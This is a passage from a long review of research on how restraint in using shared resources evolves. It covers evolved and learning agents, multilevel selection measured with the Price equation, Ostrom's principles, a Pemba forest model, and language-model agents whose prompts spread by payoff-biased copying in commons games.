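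In this example, a joint score is enough to keep selfishness from spreading, even if the players have different networks. But selection on a network is only about a fifth as strong in a random group of five as when all five players share that network, because each network supplies only a fifth of the motives behind the joint score.

*Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) reports a similar comparison with groups of four. The agents had small evolved networks and spent 100 steps collecting food in a room. Some groups were four clones, and others were drawn at random from the population. In both kinds of group, all four members received the same score, based on the group's average, its poorest member or its richest member.

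Groups of clones scored by their average or poorest member collected the most food. This fits the argument about sharing, but clones may also do well because they evolve with predictable partners. The task also didn't require restraint, since food left uneaten brought the group nothing. Schossau and colleagues say it is still unknown how their method would work if some agents were selfish.

The hand-made motives provide more direct evidence about exploitation. Hughes and colleagues found that guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it, and described guilty agents as quite exploitable. Envy works better among selfish players because it leads agents to fine them. The evolved Cleanup motive may well share guilt's weakness, because a selfish player could eat apples while the others cleaned. Wang and colleagues could have tested their evolved motives by putting one selfish learner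 into a trained group, but they report no such test.

A generous agent might also protect itself by recognising selfish partners. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) models the evolution of preferences instead of fixed strategies, and finds that altruistic preferences can be stable in a wide range of two-strategy games. But players in this model know exactly how altruistic their opponents are. Players in Harvest would have to work this out from one another's behaviour, and a selfish player might be able to hide its motives.

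### What counts as success for a group

A group's joint return does not measure how its members divide it. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested several hand-designed motives in Cleanup with five players. The motive that produced the most apples, about 1,530 a game, gave each agent extra reward when the others did well. Under this motive, the two poorest players did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest got no apples. Selection on the joint return would still favour it over all the other motives tested.

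Agents with another motive, based on inequity aversion, produced about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Mohamed and colleagues also measured each group's Nash welfare, a kind of geometric mean that falls when some members get very little. The more equal group scored 270 and the more productive one 70.

Schossau and colleagues achieved something similar by scoring each group on its poorest member. In clone groups, this led to nearly equal shares, and the amount of food collected did not differ significantly from when they scored groups on the average. This score could work poorly in Cleanup, though. The group with 1,530 apples would score zero because one player got nothing, and so would a group that never cleaned the river. Selection wouldn't favor the first group, even though it had solved most of the problem. Nash welfare avoids this because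 it gives some credit for a large but unequal harvest.

### When agents cannot see one another's rewards

Wang and colleagues assumed that every agent knows exactly what rewards the others receive, which they acknowledged is unrealistic. Mohamed and colleagues tested whether agents could manage with estimates. Each agent learned a model that predicted its own reward from what it saw and did, then used that model to estimate the others' rewards.

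In seven-player Harvest, agents using the best version of this method got twice the return of ordinary independent learners. They also ate their apples four times as late in the game on average, which suggests that the supply lasted much longer. Agents that knew the true rewards got an even higher total return, but nearly all of the extra went to one agent.

Inequity aversion with true rewards gave the group an average return of −1,935 in this game, because agents either fined one another or hardly picked any apples. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy made Harvest sustainable, so a hand-made motive that works in one version of a game can fail badly in another. The versions differed in the number of players and the learning method, among other things, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

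To make the estimates, agents also needed access during training to everything the others observed and did. In the main experiments, all agents valued the same events equally, so a model of one agent's rewards applied to everyone. When agents could see only part of the map, one version still produced several times as much as ordinary learners in Harvest. Agents can therefore learn some restraint without seeing others' rewards. The experiments didn't test whether selection would produce the motive, because Mohamed and colleagues chose the motives and tuned their strength by comparing different settings.

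### Partial relatedness and chosen partners

Agents can share only part of a motive. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), each agent had a string of artificial genes. Its reward was its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, each weighted by h, the share of genes the two agents had in common.

Helping then raises the helper's reward if h times the benefit b exceeds the helper's loss c, which is Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness. In a population of 64 learners, each with a different genotype, agents learned to help roughly those for whom this was true. In a second experiment, agents could not tell their partners apart, and they cooperated more often when they mostly met others with the same genes.

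This shows that learners can follow Hamilton's rule when it is built into their rewards, but not that evolution would build it in. The measure h also differs from relatedness in biology, which measures how much more alike two individuals are than the population average. Each gene in these experiments had two variants, so random strangers matched at about half their genes, giving them an h of about 0.5 but a relatedness of about zero. The reward therefore encouraged strangers to help one another whenever b was more than twice c, although natural selection would not favour such help.

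The earlier *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rewarded agents for the success of their genes in a world where food regrew. Once only one family was left, its members could wait until the food on a tile had fully regrown before stepping onto it. By then the group had no competing motives, as with Wang and colleagues' shared networks.

Agents can also create assortment by choosing their partners. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024), 900 learners sat on a grid with four neighbours each. Learners used one network to decide whether to cooperate and another to decide which neighbours to play with. A pair played only if both agreed. Two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero.

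With b = 1.20, almost 99% of agents learned to cooperate. In a comparison model where agents copied successful neighbours, only 54% cooperated even at b = 1.1. Early in training, pairs of cooperators agreed to play 77% of the time and pairs of defectors 45%. Cooperators formed clusters that gradually expanded, much like restrained strains in populations with limited movement. But cooperation was sensitive to small changes in b, and only 29% of agents cooperated at b = 1.26.

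The agents learned both from their own experience and from the average reward for the other action across the whole population. Cooperators also lost nothing by refusing to play with a defector, because they would have earned nothing from playing with one. At a shared lake, though, refusing to deal with a greedy user doesn't stop it from fishing. Ren and Zeng's result would carry over to such a resource only if restrained agents could keep greedy ones out or move elsewhere together.

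### When nobody scores the group

Selection can also change how agents learn. Wang and colleagues evolved their agents' learning rate and tendency to explore, selecting both by individual returns. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, focused on exploration in agents that learned whether to contribute to a common pool. A setting called temperature determined how often an agent tried actions with lower estimated payoffs. Agents died at random, and those with higher payoffs were more likely to produce the replacements.

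Selection raised the temperature, lowered it or moved it to an intermediate value, depending on how contributions turned into rewards, so evolution should not be expected to produce a single level of exploration. Mintz and Fu call their system a form of multilevel selection, but its two levels are actions and agents, and selection does not favor groups for their joint success.

Some of the cooperation in their simulations was a mistake. In one game without births or deaths, a contributor gave up 1 and got back 0.9, but agents with a high learning rate still contributed about 85% of the time. At the temperature used, agents that had judged the payoffs correctly would have contributed about 45% of the time. In a group of five, most of an agent's payoff depended on what the others did, so the effect of its own choice was hard to learn. An agent that contributes by mistake looks generous, but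 it would probably stop if it learned better.

Motives can evolve without anyone assigning scores. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) simulated predators and prey that needed energy to survive and reproduce. The weights in each animal's reward function determined how rewarding it was to eat, to move and to see predators or prey. Offspring inherited their parents' weights, with mutations, but learned how to behave from scratch.

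Predators with large mouths caught prey more easily, yet they often evolved a negative reward for eating. In one run, predators with strong positive rewards for eating and for seeing prey became common, the prey population crashed, and the predators died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a negative reward for eating may help predators hunt sustainably.

This could be restraint, or large-mouthed predators might catch enough prey by accident to have little need for a food reward. To find out, one could add a few greedier predators to an established population and count their offspring. If the newcomers left more offspring than the residents at first but later ran out of prey, the residents would have been showing restraint.

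## Simulated populations with local resources, births and deaths

Kanagawa and Doya's predators and prey survived or died depending on their own energy supply, but inherited rewards still guided what they learned. Other researchers have built populations without rewards, in which agents inherit their behaviour from a parent or copy it from a neighbour. Nobody scores individuals or groups, so any restraint has to come from which agents starve, which breed and which are copied.

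### Foragers in a world that never resets

Perolat and colleagues restarted their apple game about every 1,000 steps, so a group that stripped the map always got a fresh one. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) removed the restarts. They ran an enlarged version of the game for a million steps on a map of 400 by 200 cells, and each generation inherited the landscape the previous one left. They describe a population of thousands, though their listed settings cap it at 1,000.

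Food grew mostly beside other food. In the most fertile part of the map, food took about 500 steps on average to grow in an empty cell next to other food. In a cell with no food nearby, it took about 20,000 steps, roughly 30 times an agent's longest possible life. Overharvesting could therefore leave an area bare for many generations.

A small neural network with some memory controlled each agent. The network's connections stayed fixed for the agent's life, and each child received a copy with small random changes. One item of food supplied enough energy for 40 steps. An agent that kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps had a child in its own cell. An agent whose energy stayed too low for 200 steps died.

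The population collapsed in three of the five runs, even though Hamon and colleagues had adjusted the settings to make the world stable. In the run they analysed most closely, food was abundant at first and fast-moving agents did well. As food ran down, a second type became common and lived alongside the first, staying beside a patch, eating now and then, and letting the patch spread. Most of the map was bare by then, but large patches survived, especially in the corners. The other surviving population stripped nearly all its patches and consisted mostly of agents that travelled around eating scattered food.

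Careful foraging lasted in one run out of five. This shows that it can arise without anyone rewarding it, but five runs are too few to estimate how often it does.

### Testing foragers one at a time

To see what the agents had evolved to do, Hamon and colleagues took 50 at random from the end of the run and put each one alone in a small "lab" world. Food did not regrow there, and the agent could not breed. They divided the time into blocks of 20 steps and measured greediness as

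(blocks in which the agent ate) / (blocks in which it had food in view)

Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At the 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at most two or three such agents, so the behaviour is probably real in several of them. This restraint also makes sense in the main world, where a dense patch of food spreads quickly and agents benefit from staying near it.

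In a second test, Hamon and colleagues let agents breed in the lab world with the most food. The average agent then ate more, though the group slowed down again as its members spread out. They conclude that careful foragers become greedier when they have competitors, but they averaged over all 50 agents, so the test does not show whether the nine careful ones changed.

These nine were probably not restrained in the sense used here. An agent could store only three food items' worth of energy, and energy above the threshold did not make it breed faster, so an agent with enough to eat could leave food alone without having fewer offspring. Adding a few greedier agents to the main world and counting each group's descendants, as with Kanagawa and Doya's predators, would show whether careful foragers left fewer descendants than they could have.

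Because children were born next to their parents, the food a forager left uneaten often went to its own offspring. Hamon and colleagues suggested that kin selection might have made parents less greedy, but left the question to later work. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) tested kin selection for a different behaviour: agents could give up energy to feed a neighbour. Agents fed others more, and favoured their own offspring more strongly, in worlds where being fed did more to lengthen an infant's life. Scattering newborns across the map weakened this pattern much more than preventing parents from recognising their young.

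Being born beside a parent therefore mattered for feeding, and it may matter for restraint too. But food in this simulation appeared at the same rate everywhere, no matter how much agents had eaten nearby, so leaving food uneaten could not help it regrow. Repeating the earlier simulation with births scattered instead of beside a parent would be a more direct test.

### Harvesters that inherit rules

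Zandee and colleagues put the same kind of agent in two worlds, each a 41-by-41 grid of patches with opposite edges joined. Each patch can hold one agent. In one world, every patch has its own stock, with the same capacity and growth rate as the lake in the earlier example (K = 100 and r = 0.5). Each stock passes 1% of its contents to the eight surrounding patches every step. In the other world, all agents share one stock with the same capacity as the 1,681 local stocks combined.

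The most that an agent can harvest in a step is proportional to

M^(3/4) · E / (E + h)

where M is its body mass, E is the amount of resource it can reach and h is a small constant. A full-grown agent weighs ten times as much as a newborn and can take about 5.6 times as much. Because h is small, this limit hardly falls until the resource is nearly gone, so an agent's catch gives little warning of a collapse. Unrestrained agents always harvest at the limit. Restrained agents never take more than the maximum sustainable yield.

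Agents use energy to stay alive, and more if they fight or move. Those that run out die. The others grow, and a large enough agent with energy to spare has a child if a neighbouring patch is empty. The child inherits its parent's harvesting strategy, a colour that marks its group, and three rules:

| Rule | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Whom to attack | Nobody, neighbours of another colour, or every neighbour |
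| Whom to admit to the agent's patch | Everyone, neighbours of the same colour, or nobody |
| Whether to monitor | No, or yes, sharing only with agents that have the same harvesting strategy |

Each inherited trait has a 10% chance of mutating at birth. During its life, an agent with a heavier neighbour also has a 10% chance per step of copying that neighbour's traits. This is a form of payoff-biased imitation in which body mass is the measure of success.

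### One stock or many

When all agents shared one stock, every population died out, on average at step 123. Agents that avoid starvation and fights typically live for about 60 steps, so the populations lasted about two lifetimes.

With local stocks, 98% of runs reached step 1,000, though their populations crashed early. Total mass peaked around step 25 and had fallen to 40% of that peak on average by step 100, as unrestrained agents ruined their surroundings and starved. The restrained survivors then spread slowly into the empty areas as the resource gradually returned, and restraint was the dominant strategy by about step 300. Greedy strains failed in much the same way in the virus experiments with limited movement.

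Zandee and colleagues treated agents of the same colour as a group and used the Price equation to separate selection between groups from selection within them:

| | One shared stock | Local stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the run covered | All of it | First half |
| Selection between groups | Against restraint in 71% of intervals | For restraint in 96% of intervals |
| Selection within groups | Against restraint in 78% of intervals | For restraint in 12% of intervals |

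Selection within groups mostly opposed restraint in both worlds, but selection between groups differed. When a restrained group shares its stock with all the others, they can harvest what it spares. Its members harvest less and leave fewer descendants, so competition between groups favors those that harvest fastest.

The researchers relate this to a rule from earlier work on cultural evolution, which compares the scale of the dilemma with the level of selection. The scale of the dilemma is the set of users who bear the consequences of overuse. The level of selection is the level, such as individuals or groups, at which competition most affects which traits spread. Restraint can evolve if selection acts mainly on groups and each group bears the consequences of its own harvest. It fails if all the competing groups share those consequences, however strongly the groups compete.

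This is discouraging for a resource like the atmosphere, which everybody shares. *On the needed evolution of sustainability science* (2015) questions whether multilevel selection can help policymakers with problems as large as climate change. Zandee and colleagues don't think global dilemmas must end in collapse. They cite the protection of the ozone layer and argue that such cases require deliberate change. Their agents can't foresee a collapse or negotiate, so the simulation can't show what users who can do both would achieve.

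The comparison between the two worlds also varies two things at once. Local stocks are smaller, and only local stocks let agents keep others out. Either difference could explain why restraint survived in the local world. Running that world with every patch open to all neighbours would help separate the two effects.

### Counting descendants

The method for splitting selection into two parts comes from Hermsen (2022), in *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model*. It works for any population in which one can record who inherits or copies from whom:

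1. At the start of an interval, give every agent a unique tag and record its trait (1 for restrained, 0 for greedy) and its group.
2. Pass the tag on with the trait. A child gets its parent's tag, and an agent that copies another takes the tag of the agent it copied. A survivor that copies nobody keeps its own.
3. At the end of the interval, count how many living agents carry each tag. Divide each count by the average count to get the relative fitness, w, of each original agent.
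4. Calculate the covariance between w and the trait over all the original agents. This is the total effect of selection.
5. Find the average w and the average trait in each original group, and calculate their covariance across groups, weighting each group by its size. This is selection between groups. Subtract it from the total to get selection within groups.

Agents in the harvesting model can copy one trait without the others, so each trait needs its own set of tags. With one shared set, an agent that copied a neighbour's colour but not its harvesting strategy might count as that neighbour's descendant.

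Suppose there are four red agents, three of them restrained, and four blue agents, one of them restrained. At the end of the interval, eight agents are alive. Five carry tags from the restrained red agents, two carry the tag of the greedy red agent, and one carries a tag from a greedy blue agent. One of the five with restrained red tags might be a blue agent that copied a red neighbour.

The restrained share rose from 4/8 to 5/8, so the total effect of selection is +0.125. Red agents left 1.75 descendants on average and blue agents 0.25, so red is 0.75 above the average in fitness. Red is also 0.25 above the average in restraint, and blue is below by the same amounts. The between-group term is 0.75 × 0.25 = +0.1875. Subtracting this from the total leaves −0.0625 for selection within groups.

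This procedure leaves out mutation and copying errors, which researchers have to measure separately. The result also depends on the length of the interval, which Zandee and colleagues do not state. If the interval is very short, most agents survive it and count as their own single descendant. If it is long, agents may have moved or changed groups several times since their group was recorded.

In Hermsen's model, agents help their neighbours to their own detriment and compete with others over a somewhat longer distance. When they move slowly, they gather into colonies that grow, split and die, although no rule in the model specifies this. Even after the average level of helping had settled, selection within colonies opposed helping in 97.6% of 80-generation intervals, and selection between colonies favoured it in 98.7%. The average stayed steady because these two strong forces cancelled out.

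### Do the colours mark real groups?

How a researcher draws the groups does not change the total effect of selection, but it does change how that total is divided into selection within groups and selection between groups. If each colour in the example had included two restrained and two greedy agents, with everything else the same, the groups would not have differed in restraint, and the entire +0.125 would have counted as selection within groups. If all restrained agents had been red and all greedy ones blue, all of it would have counted as selection between groups.

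Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, warn that the split is meaningful only if the groups correspond to real clusters of interaction. Colours in the harvesting model only partly meet this condition. They affect behaviour, because many agents attack or exclude neighbours of another colour. But agents interact only with their neighbours and there are only ten colours, so two clusters on opposite sides of the map can share a colour and count as one group even if their members never meet.

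Colours could distort the result in either direction. Children usually inherit colour and harvesting strategy together, so a colour may mark a successful family. Some of the apparent selection between groups could then be the success of that family's own behaviour, as with the herds of fast deer. But if one colour covers both a thriving restrained cluster and a starving greedy one, the split will count the difference between them as selection within a group, which would make restraint look better for individuals than it is.

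These problems probably don't overturn the main result. Colour groups differed enough that selection between them favoured restraint in 96% of intervals, while selection within them showed the opposite pattern. But the two percentages count only how often each term was positive, not how large it was.

Hermsen instead placed the boundaries between colonies where few agents lived. Doekes and Hermsen avoid boundaries by drawing a circle of radius r around every point on the map and measuring selection among the agents inside each circle. Local selection is the average over all circles, weighted by the number of agents in each. The rest of total selection is selection between circles. Repeating this with larger circles shows the distance at which selection changes direction. The method requires only each agent's position and trait at the start and its number of descendants at the end.

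They tried this method on a simulated disease similar to the host and consumer model described earlier. While transmissibility was still rising, processes within about five grid sites favoured faster transmission, and those over longer distances favoured restraint. When hosts bred more slowly, the patches of hosts and infection became larger, and the distance at which selection changed direction grew in proportion. Applying the same method to the harvesters would show whether their restraint depended on clusters of neighbours, whatever their colour.

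### What a local harvester gives up

Restrained harvesters usually left fewer descendants than greedy agents of the same colour. As with the restrained agents in pairs, this does not prove that they would have done better by taking more.

How much an agent gives up by restraining itself depends on who can use its patch. An agent that admits nobody is close to a sole owner, so it has a selfish reason to spare its stock. In a commons where members monitor one another, an agent that turns greedy loses access to its restrained neighbours' patches, so restraint may be the better choice for each member. Restraint is most clearly a sacrifice in a commons without monitoring, where an agent that takes more keeps its access to everyone else's patches.

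Sharing within a colour and monitoring both became the dominant rules in the local world, so much of the restraint later in the run was probably a prudent response to enforcement. Enforcement is also unrealistically easy, because monitors always know their neighbours' strategies and monitoring uses no energy, so no agent can save energy by leaving it to others.

Zandee and colleagues could measure how many descendants an agent loses by being restrained. They could take a settled population, make one restrained agent greedy, and compare how many descendants it leaves with how many it leaves in an unchanged run. They would need to follow the descendants for many generations, because a greedy strain's early lead can be misleading, as it was in the earlier grid model.

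### Rules that limit competition within groups

The three rules in the harvesting model come from Ostrom's research on how real communities manage shared resources. She compared groups that had kept a fishery, forest or irrigation system going with groups that had failed, and identified eight design principles. Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013), in *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*, list them as follows:

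| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who belongs to the group and what it shares |
| Fair returns | Members who contribute more receive more |
| Collective choice | Members make at least some of their own rules |
| Monitoring | Members can detect overuse cheaply |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start with a reminder and become more severe |
| Conflict resolution | The group settles disputes quickly and fairly |
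| Right to organise | Outside authorities let the group run its own affairs |
| Coordination | Groups in a larger system coordinate at a suitable scale |

Wilson and colleagues argue that these principles work by limiting how much one member can gain at another's expense, so that members can do well mainly by helping the whole group succeed. For example, fair returns reduce the disadvantage of working for the group, while monitoring and sanctions reduce the advantage of overuse. The principles can therefore support cooperation among non-relatives, which matters because human groups often include many of them.

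In the first half of the harvesting model's run, selection between colour groups favoured attacking only agents of other colours in 82% of intervals, sharing only with agents of the same colour in 87%, and monitoring in 94%. Agents that attacked every neighbour soon died out. Zandee and colleagues think these results support the idea that Ostrom's principles can spread through competition between groups.

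However, the starting conditions favored these rules. Each run began with ten clusters of agents that already had characteristic combinations of rules. Zandee and colleagues say that shared property became the most common arrangement when agents were strongly clustered at the start, and that this differs from an earlier model's result. Their experiment shows which rules prevail once they exist, but it is much weaker evidence that groups with such rules would form from a scattered population.

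### Keeping outsiders out comes first

The harvesting model cannot separate the effect of small stocks from the effect of exclusion. Researchers who have long studied forest communities on Pemba, an island in Tanzania, built a model that does this better. It simulates 100 groups of 30 agents, each group with its own stock. At first, agents could freely harvest other groups' stocks.

Agents could pay for two kinds of enforcement. Patrols enforced rights of access by seizing what outsiders had harvested. Inspections enforced limits on use by seizing the harvest of members who took more than the group's limit, which was the median of what its members preferred. No agents died and no groups disappeared in this model. Agents changed only by copying others who had earned more, from their own group or another.

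Local stocks alone did not produce sustainable limits. Without patrols, outsiders took much of what a careful group spared, and members could avoid their own group's limit by harvesting elsewhere. A sustainable limit therefore did little for a group, and limits drifted at random. Once groups kept outsiders out, those with sustainable limits earned more, and agents in other groups began to copy them.

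This copying between groups was the only way group success could affect which traits spread. Agents that compared themselves only with their own group copied its greediest members, because they earned the most. When agents looked at other groups, they could see that everyone in a careful group earned more. Sustainable limits became more likely to spread as agents copied outsiders more often, but very frequent copying made the groups too similar and lowered earnings.

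Patrols create a dilemma of their own, because every member benefits from them but only some do the work. In most simulations, patrolling did not spread unless patrollers could keep what they seized. Even then, it could rise and fall in cycles. More patrols meant fewer intruders and less to seize, so patrolling was no longer worthwhile and the intruders returned. If the stock fell too low, seizures no longer made up for the effort of patrolling, and patrols could disappear for good.

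Competition between groups favoured restraint only once a stock was below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield, where the interests of the individual and the group diverged. Above that level, taking more was better for both, so selection between groups first pushed harvests up towards the point where a small excess can cause a collapse.

Events on Pemba fit the order in which rights evolved in the model. Around 2010, a conservation project began giving some communities legal control of their forests. By the time the project ended, communities without such control were complaining that people from the protected areas were cutting their trees, and they asked the government for the same rights. Communities that suffered more theft put more effort into guarding their boundaries but did less to limit their own harvests. Because these observations inspired the model, they are not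 an independent test of it.

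## Language-model agents that copy successful peers

In the model inspired by Pemba, restraint spread because agents could copy members of more successful groups. Behaviour can spread among language-model agents in a similar way. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A language-model agent is such a program given a goal, some tools and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions for how to act. Retraining a model takes a lot of computing power, but people can switch to another model or paste in somebody else's prompt in a minute. If they keep adopting the set-ups that earn the most, the mix of agents changes even though no model learns anything.

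### Selection on prompts, and a control without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty agents, identical except for their prompts, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All ran the same model. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, the system replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

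The agents had no memory and never found out how the market paid them. Even so, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, answers became about half as long and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nothing in that market penalised accuracy. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right, so selection against token use also lowered accuracy. Restraint could likewise rise or fall as a side effect of selection on something else.

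A language model reworded the prompts, and it might have made them more careful whether or not careful prompts earned more. To check, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version with no payments, in which the system removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs this rise was not statistically significant, but it was half as large as the 57-point rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. That market finished 27 points above the neutral version, which is a better estimate of the effect of selection than the full 57 points.

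Chance alone also eliminates many lineages. Of the 20 founding prompts, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the neutral runs, compared with 5.1 in the accuracy market. The success of a few lineages is therefore weak evidence of selection. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, a 2024 study by Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral runs for comparison. Cooperation rose over ten generations among some of its agents, but the way models rewrite strategies might have caused the rise.

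### Hundreds of users, in groups of 4 or 64

According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), tests of how language models use a renewable resource largely go back to GovSim (2024), in which most groups failed to preserve the resource. Such tests usually involve small groups because each agent has to consult a model every round. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having each model write its strategy in advance.

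Three small, cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote the strategies. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half of the prompts were for a "Collective" strategy and used words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half were for a "Selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each of three games.

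The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and a type of prompt. In every generation:

1. The simulation formed random groups of 4 or 64 (in separate experiments) until every user had played four games of 20 rounds.
2. Each user compared its total payoff with that of one random peer and could copy that peer's model and type of prompt. The probability followed the usual payoff-biased rule, with the strength of selection written β instead of δ.
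3. Each user's model and type of prompt also had a 0.25% chance each of changing at random.
4. A user whose set-up had changed drew a new program from the matching collection.

Payoffs ranged from 0 to 1 and β was 1, so a user copied a peer whose payoff was 0.1 higher about 52.5% of the time. This bias was slight, but it acted for 2,000 generations.

In the common-pool game, the resource started full. Each round, a restrained user in a group of n took 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one took 1/n. A fully restrained group therefore took half of the stock, which grew back completely, while a fully greedy group emptied it in one round. Willis and colleagues measured welfare by placing the group's total harvest on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

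Over the last 100 generations, welfare averaged 91% in groups of 4 and 15% in groups of 64. Collective prompts made up 56% of the population in the small groups and 19% in the large ones. Groups of 64 also did worse in the other two games, which were about contributing to a common fund and averting a shared disaster.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains the difference. Small random groups vary more in composition, so some consist entirely of users with Collective prompts, and the success of those groups could spread the prompts.

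### What one user can change in a group of four

The rules of the game suggest a simpler reason. Suppose each user always harvests the same way, whatever the others do. The stock can then last indefinitely only if more than two thirds of the group are restrained, which means at least three users in a group of four. The table shows one user's total harvest over 20 rounds, where 1 is the amount a restrained user takes from a full stock.

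| Restrained users among the other three | Total if the user is restrained | Total if the user is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

With three restrained partners, a user does slightly better by being greedy. But if one partner is already greedy, even a selfish user does much better by holding back, because a second greedy user would destroy the resource.

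In a group of 64, one user hardly affects the stock. A greedy user with 63 restrained partners collects about 39 over the game, compared with 20 if it holds back. A greedy user also collects more than a restrained one with every other mix of partners.

These totals are enough to produce the contrast between the two group sizes. If half the population is restrained, restrained users in random groups of four average 8.2 and greedy users average 6.6. Payoff-biased copying then raises the restrained share to about 84%, where the two types do equally well. In groups of 64, payoff-biased copying favours greed whatever share of the population is restrained.

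Under the Price equation, this still counts as selection between groups, because greedy users collect twice as much as restrained ones in every mixed group. But it doesn't require groups made up entirely of restrained users, and much of the restraint is in the user's own interest. The programs in the experiment could react to earlier rounds, so the totals are only a rough guide to what they did.

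### A selfish prompt that preserved the resource

It is also unclear whether Collective prompts caused the good results in small groups. In a separate test with groups of four, Gemini's programs preserved the resource well with every mix of prompts, even when all four users had Selfish prompts. Gemini came to dominate the small-group population, where 43% of users ran it with a Collective prompt and 41% with a Selfish one.

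Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker and stronger selection:

| Strength of selection, β | Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective prompts, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 83% | 36% | 24% |
| 1 | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 12% | 94% | 6% | 8% |

In small groups, welfare rose as selection grew stronger, while Collective prompts nearly disappeared. At β = 4, welfare was higher than under weaker selection, and 87% of users ran Gemini with a Selfish prompt. This suggests that the spread of Collective prompts was not what preserved the resource. Willis and colleagues also attribute the rise in welfare to strong selection, which spread a model that does well in small groups even with Selfish prompts.

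There was no neutral run, but under the simulation's rules, random changes turn Collective prompts into Selfish ones as often as the reverse, so Collective prompts would average 50% without selection. The observed 56%, with a standard error of 2 points, is only slightly higher. The 19% in large groups is far below 50%, so selection clearly opposed Collective prompts there. Neutral welfare is harder to work out because it depends on how the programs interact.

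Group selection may still have contributed. Among users of Claude and GPT, Collective prompts were several times as common as Selfish ones in small groups, although these users made up only 16% of the population. Groups with several Gemini users may also have outperformed the rest, and selection between groups would then have favoured a model rather than a type of prompt. Applying the Price equation to the recorded groups would help settle this.

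In another check, Willis and colleagues let users play 16 games per generation instead of 4, which averages out the luck of having good partners, and the results hardly changed. This doesn't rule out group selection either, because random groups of four give restrained users the same average advantage however many games they play.

It is also unclear whether Gemini's programs would hold up against a program that is always greedy. The test of different mixes used only Gemini's own programs, and a group that runs a single model can be more fragile than it looks. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) gives an example in which six players must contribute a total of 120 units to a pool over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. If each player contributes a fair share of 2 per round, they reach the target exactly, so if one stops in the last round, they end up with 118 and miss it. Putting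 one always-greedy program into groups of Gemini programs would show whether it earns more than they do.

### Ten villagers and one lake

Gupta and colleagues studied a single group of ten language-model agents playing villagers who fish in a shared lake. Each villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to its effort times the number of fish. A villager must eat a fixed amount every round and dies if its savings run out. A run ends when the fish are nearly gone, when the first villager dies, or after 50 rounds.

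The villagers could learn in two ways. One was imitation, in which they saw how hard others had fished and how much they had earned, and could revise their own strategies. The other was a vote. Each villager proposed a rule for the community, such as a limit on effort, and the winning proposal appeared in everyone's prompt in the next round. Gupta and colleagues removed one or both and measured how many rounds the villages lasted on average:

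| | Without voting | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| Without imitation | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| With imitation | 17.6 | About 23 |

The last figure is inferred from the overall average of 21.0, assuming each version had the same number of runs. Imitation alone made little difference, and adding it to voting seems to have shortened survival.

The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, villages running GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while those running DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B lasted 32.3. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

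Survival is also an imperfect measure of restraint, because a village could fail by fishing too little. When fish grew back quickly, some villagers with altruistic instructions starved even though the lake had plenty of fish. In the version with only voting, villages that started with selfish instructions lasted 38.2 rounds, well above that version's average. Voting may therefore have helped partly by getting villagers to fish enough.

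### Why copying within one group favours greed

We should not expect imitation within a single group to favour restraint. All the agents share the same resource, so an agent that copies a successful peer will usually be copying a greedy one.

In the ten-user lake with one greedy user, a restrained user that meets the greedy one copies it about 75% of the time, and the greedy user copies a restrained one about 25% of the time. If each user meets one random peer, then on average one restrained user meets the greedy one, so the expected number of greedy users rises from 1 to about 1.5 in one round of copying.

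As greed spreads, the stock falls and the difference in earnings between greedy and restrained agents narrows, which slows the copying but never reverses it. The Price equation gives the same result, because with only one group the term for selection between groups is zero, and selection within the group favours greed.

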